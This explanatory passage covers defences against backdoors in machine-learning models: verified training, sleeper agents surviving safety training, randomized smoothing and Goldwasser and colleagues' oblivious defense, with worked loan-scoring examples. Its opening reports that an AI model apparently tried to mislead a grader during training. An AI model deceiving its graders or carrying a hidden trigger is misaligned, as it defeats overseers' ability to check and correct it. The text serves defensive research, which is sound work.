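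Even complete training records would not show hidden goals that nobody implanted. When Claude Mythos Preview apparently tried to mislead a grader during training, nobody had tampered with the data, the weights or the seed, so a verifier would have approved the run. Voting might not help either, since models trained on separate data with the same grader could all learn to mislead it. Verified training can help certify that nobody implanted a behavior, but not that the model lacks it.

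### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor might try to remove it by training the model further, but Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their behavior through standard safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and doesn't change at all under further gradient descent, so any backdoor in it would survive. Retraining may still remove many real backdoors, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it worked.

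Goldwasser and colleagues offer a method with a proof, based on randomized smoothing. Instead of using the model's answer to an input, the buyer adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. The noise has a typical size σ. The theorem has two parts:

1. Two inputs that are much closer together than σ get almost the same averaged answer, whatever the model does.
2. If the right answers also change smoothly from one input to the next, averaging makes the model only slightly less accurate. The loss grows with σ.

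Suppose a backdoor in the loan model responds to the last digits of the requested amount, so that a request for $20,000 fails and one for $20,013 succeeds. If the bank averages the model's scores over amounts within about $500 of the one requested, both requests get nearly the same score, even if the bank doesn't know the backdoor exists.

The bank still has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An implanter who knows σ can use a bigger change, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Raising σ enough to cover the bigger change might ruin the model's ordinary decisions. The method also guarantees consistency more than correctness. If a model gives wrong answers for every input near a certain applicant, the average of those answers is wrong too.

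*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this weakness by never showing the model the suspicious input. The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 58, and asks the program for 37 + 58 and 45 − 58. The answers are 95 and 87 (−13 is the same as 87 modulo 100). The user then asks for 95 + 87 and gets 82, which is right. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority result over many random choices is almost certain to be right. An error planted at 37 + 45 makes no difference, because the user never asks the program for that sum directly.

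The researchers define a secure method as one whose result is essentially the same for every sufficiently accurate model it starts from, so an implanter cannot influence the result, even by choosing which input to attack. The implanter has more power here than in the game by Christiano and colleagues, where the trigger is chosen at random. But the defender has to know what kind of rule produces the right answers. The buyer can check the model's accuracy on random examples but generally has to assume what kind of rule it is.

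Suppose credit risk is close to a linear function of the numbers in an application. To score an applicant, the bank's software picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one and has the model score those. If the two are four and five units from the real application and score 60 and 62, the score rises by 2 per unit, so the applicant's score is 60 − 4 × 2 = 52. The software repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so a few bad scores have little effect.

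The drawback is that small errors grow. If each score in this example may be off by 0.1, the result may be off by 0.9. With many variables, random points tend to be far from the applicant, and the growth is much greater. The researchers prove results for three types of rule:

| Right answers are close to | What the method produces | How errors grow |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of n yes-or-no inputs | A complete clean model | By a constant factor |
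| A linear function of n numbers | One answer at a time | By a factor of about 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | One answer at a time | By a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants |

For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables, the last factor is about 700 million. For linear functions, the growth can fall to about n^0.9 if the noise in the true answers is harmless and some clean examples are available.

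Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The first type, Fourier-heavy functions, are those in which every pattern in the sum has a substantial weight. An accurate model of such a function must contain the same heavy patterns, whether or not it has a backdoor. The method extracts the list of patterns from the model, estimates their weights from clean data, and discards everything else in the model. This covers decision trees with 1,024 inputs that check at most ten of them before giving an answer. But the model could be wrong on no more than about one combination of inputs in a million, ignoring constant factors, and every combination would have to be equally likely.

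All these methods need only black-box access, and they work against backdoors that no efficient audit could detect. They are useful when they take fewer resources than the buyer's alternative, training a new model on clean data. For linear functions the advantage is clear, since the basic method needs no clean examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. So far the work consists of theorems without experiments, and none of the three types of rule comes close to describing how a language model should reply to a prompt.
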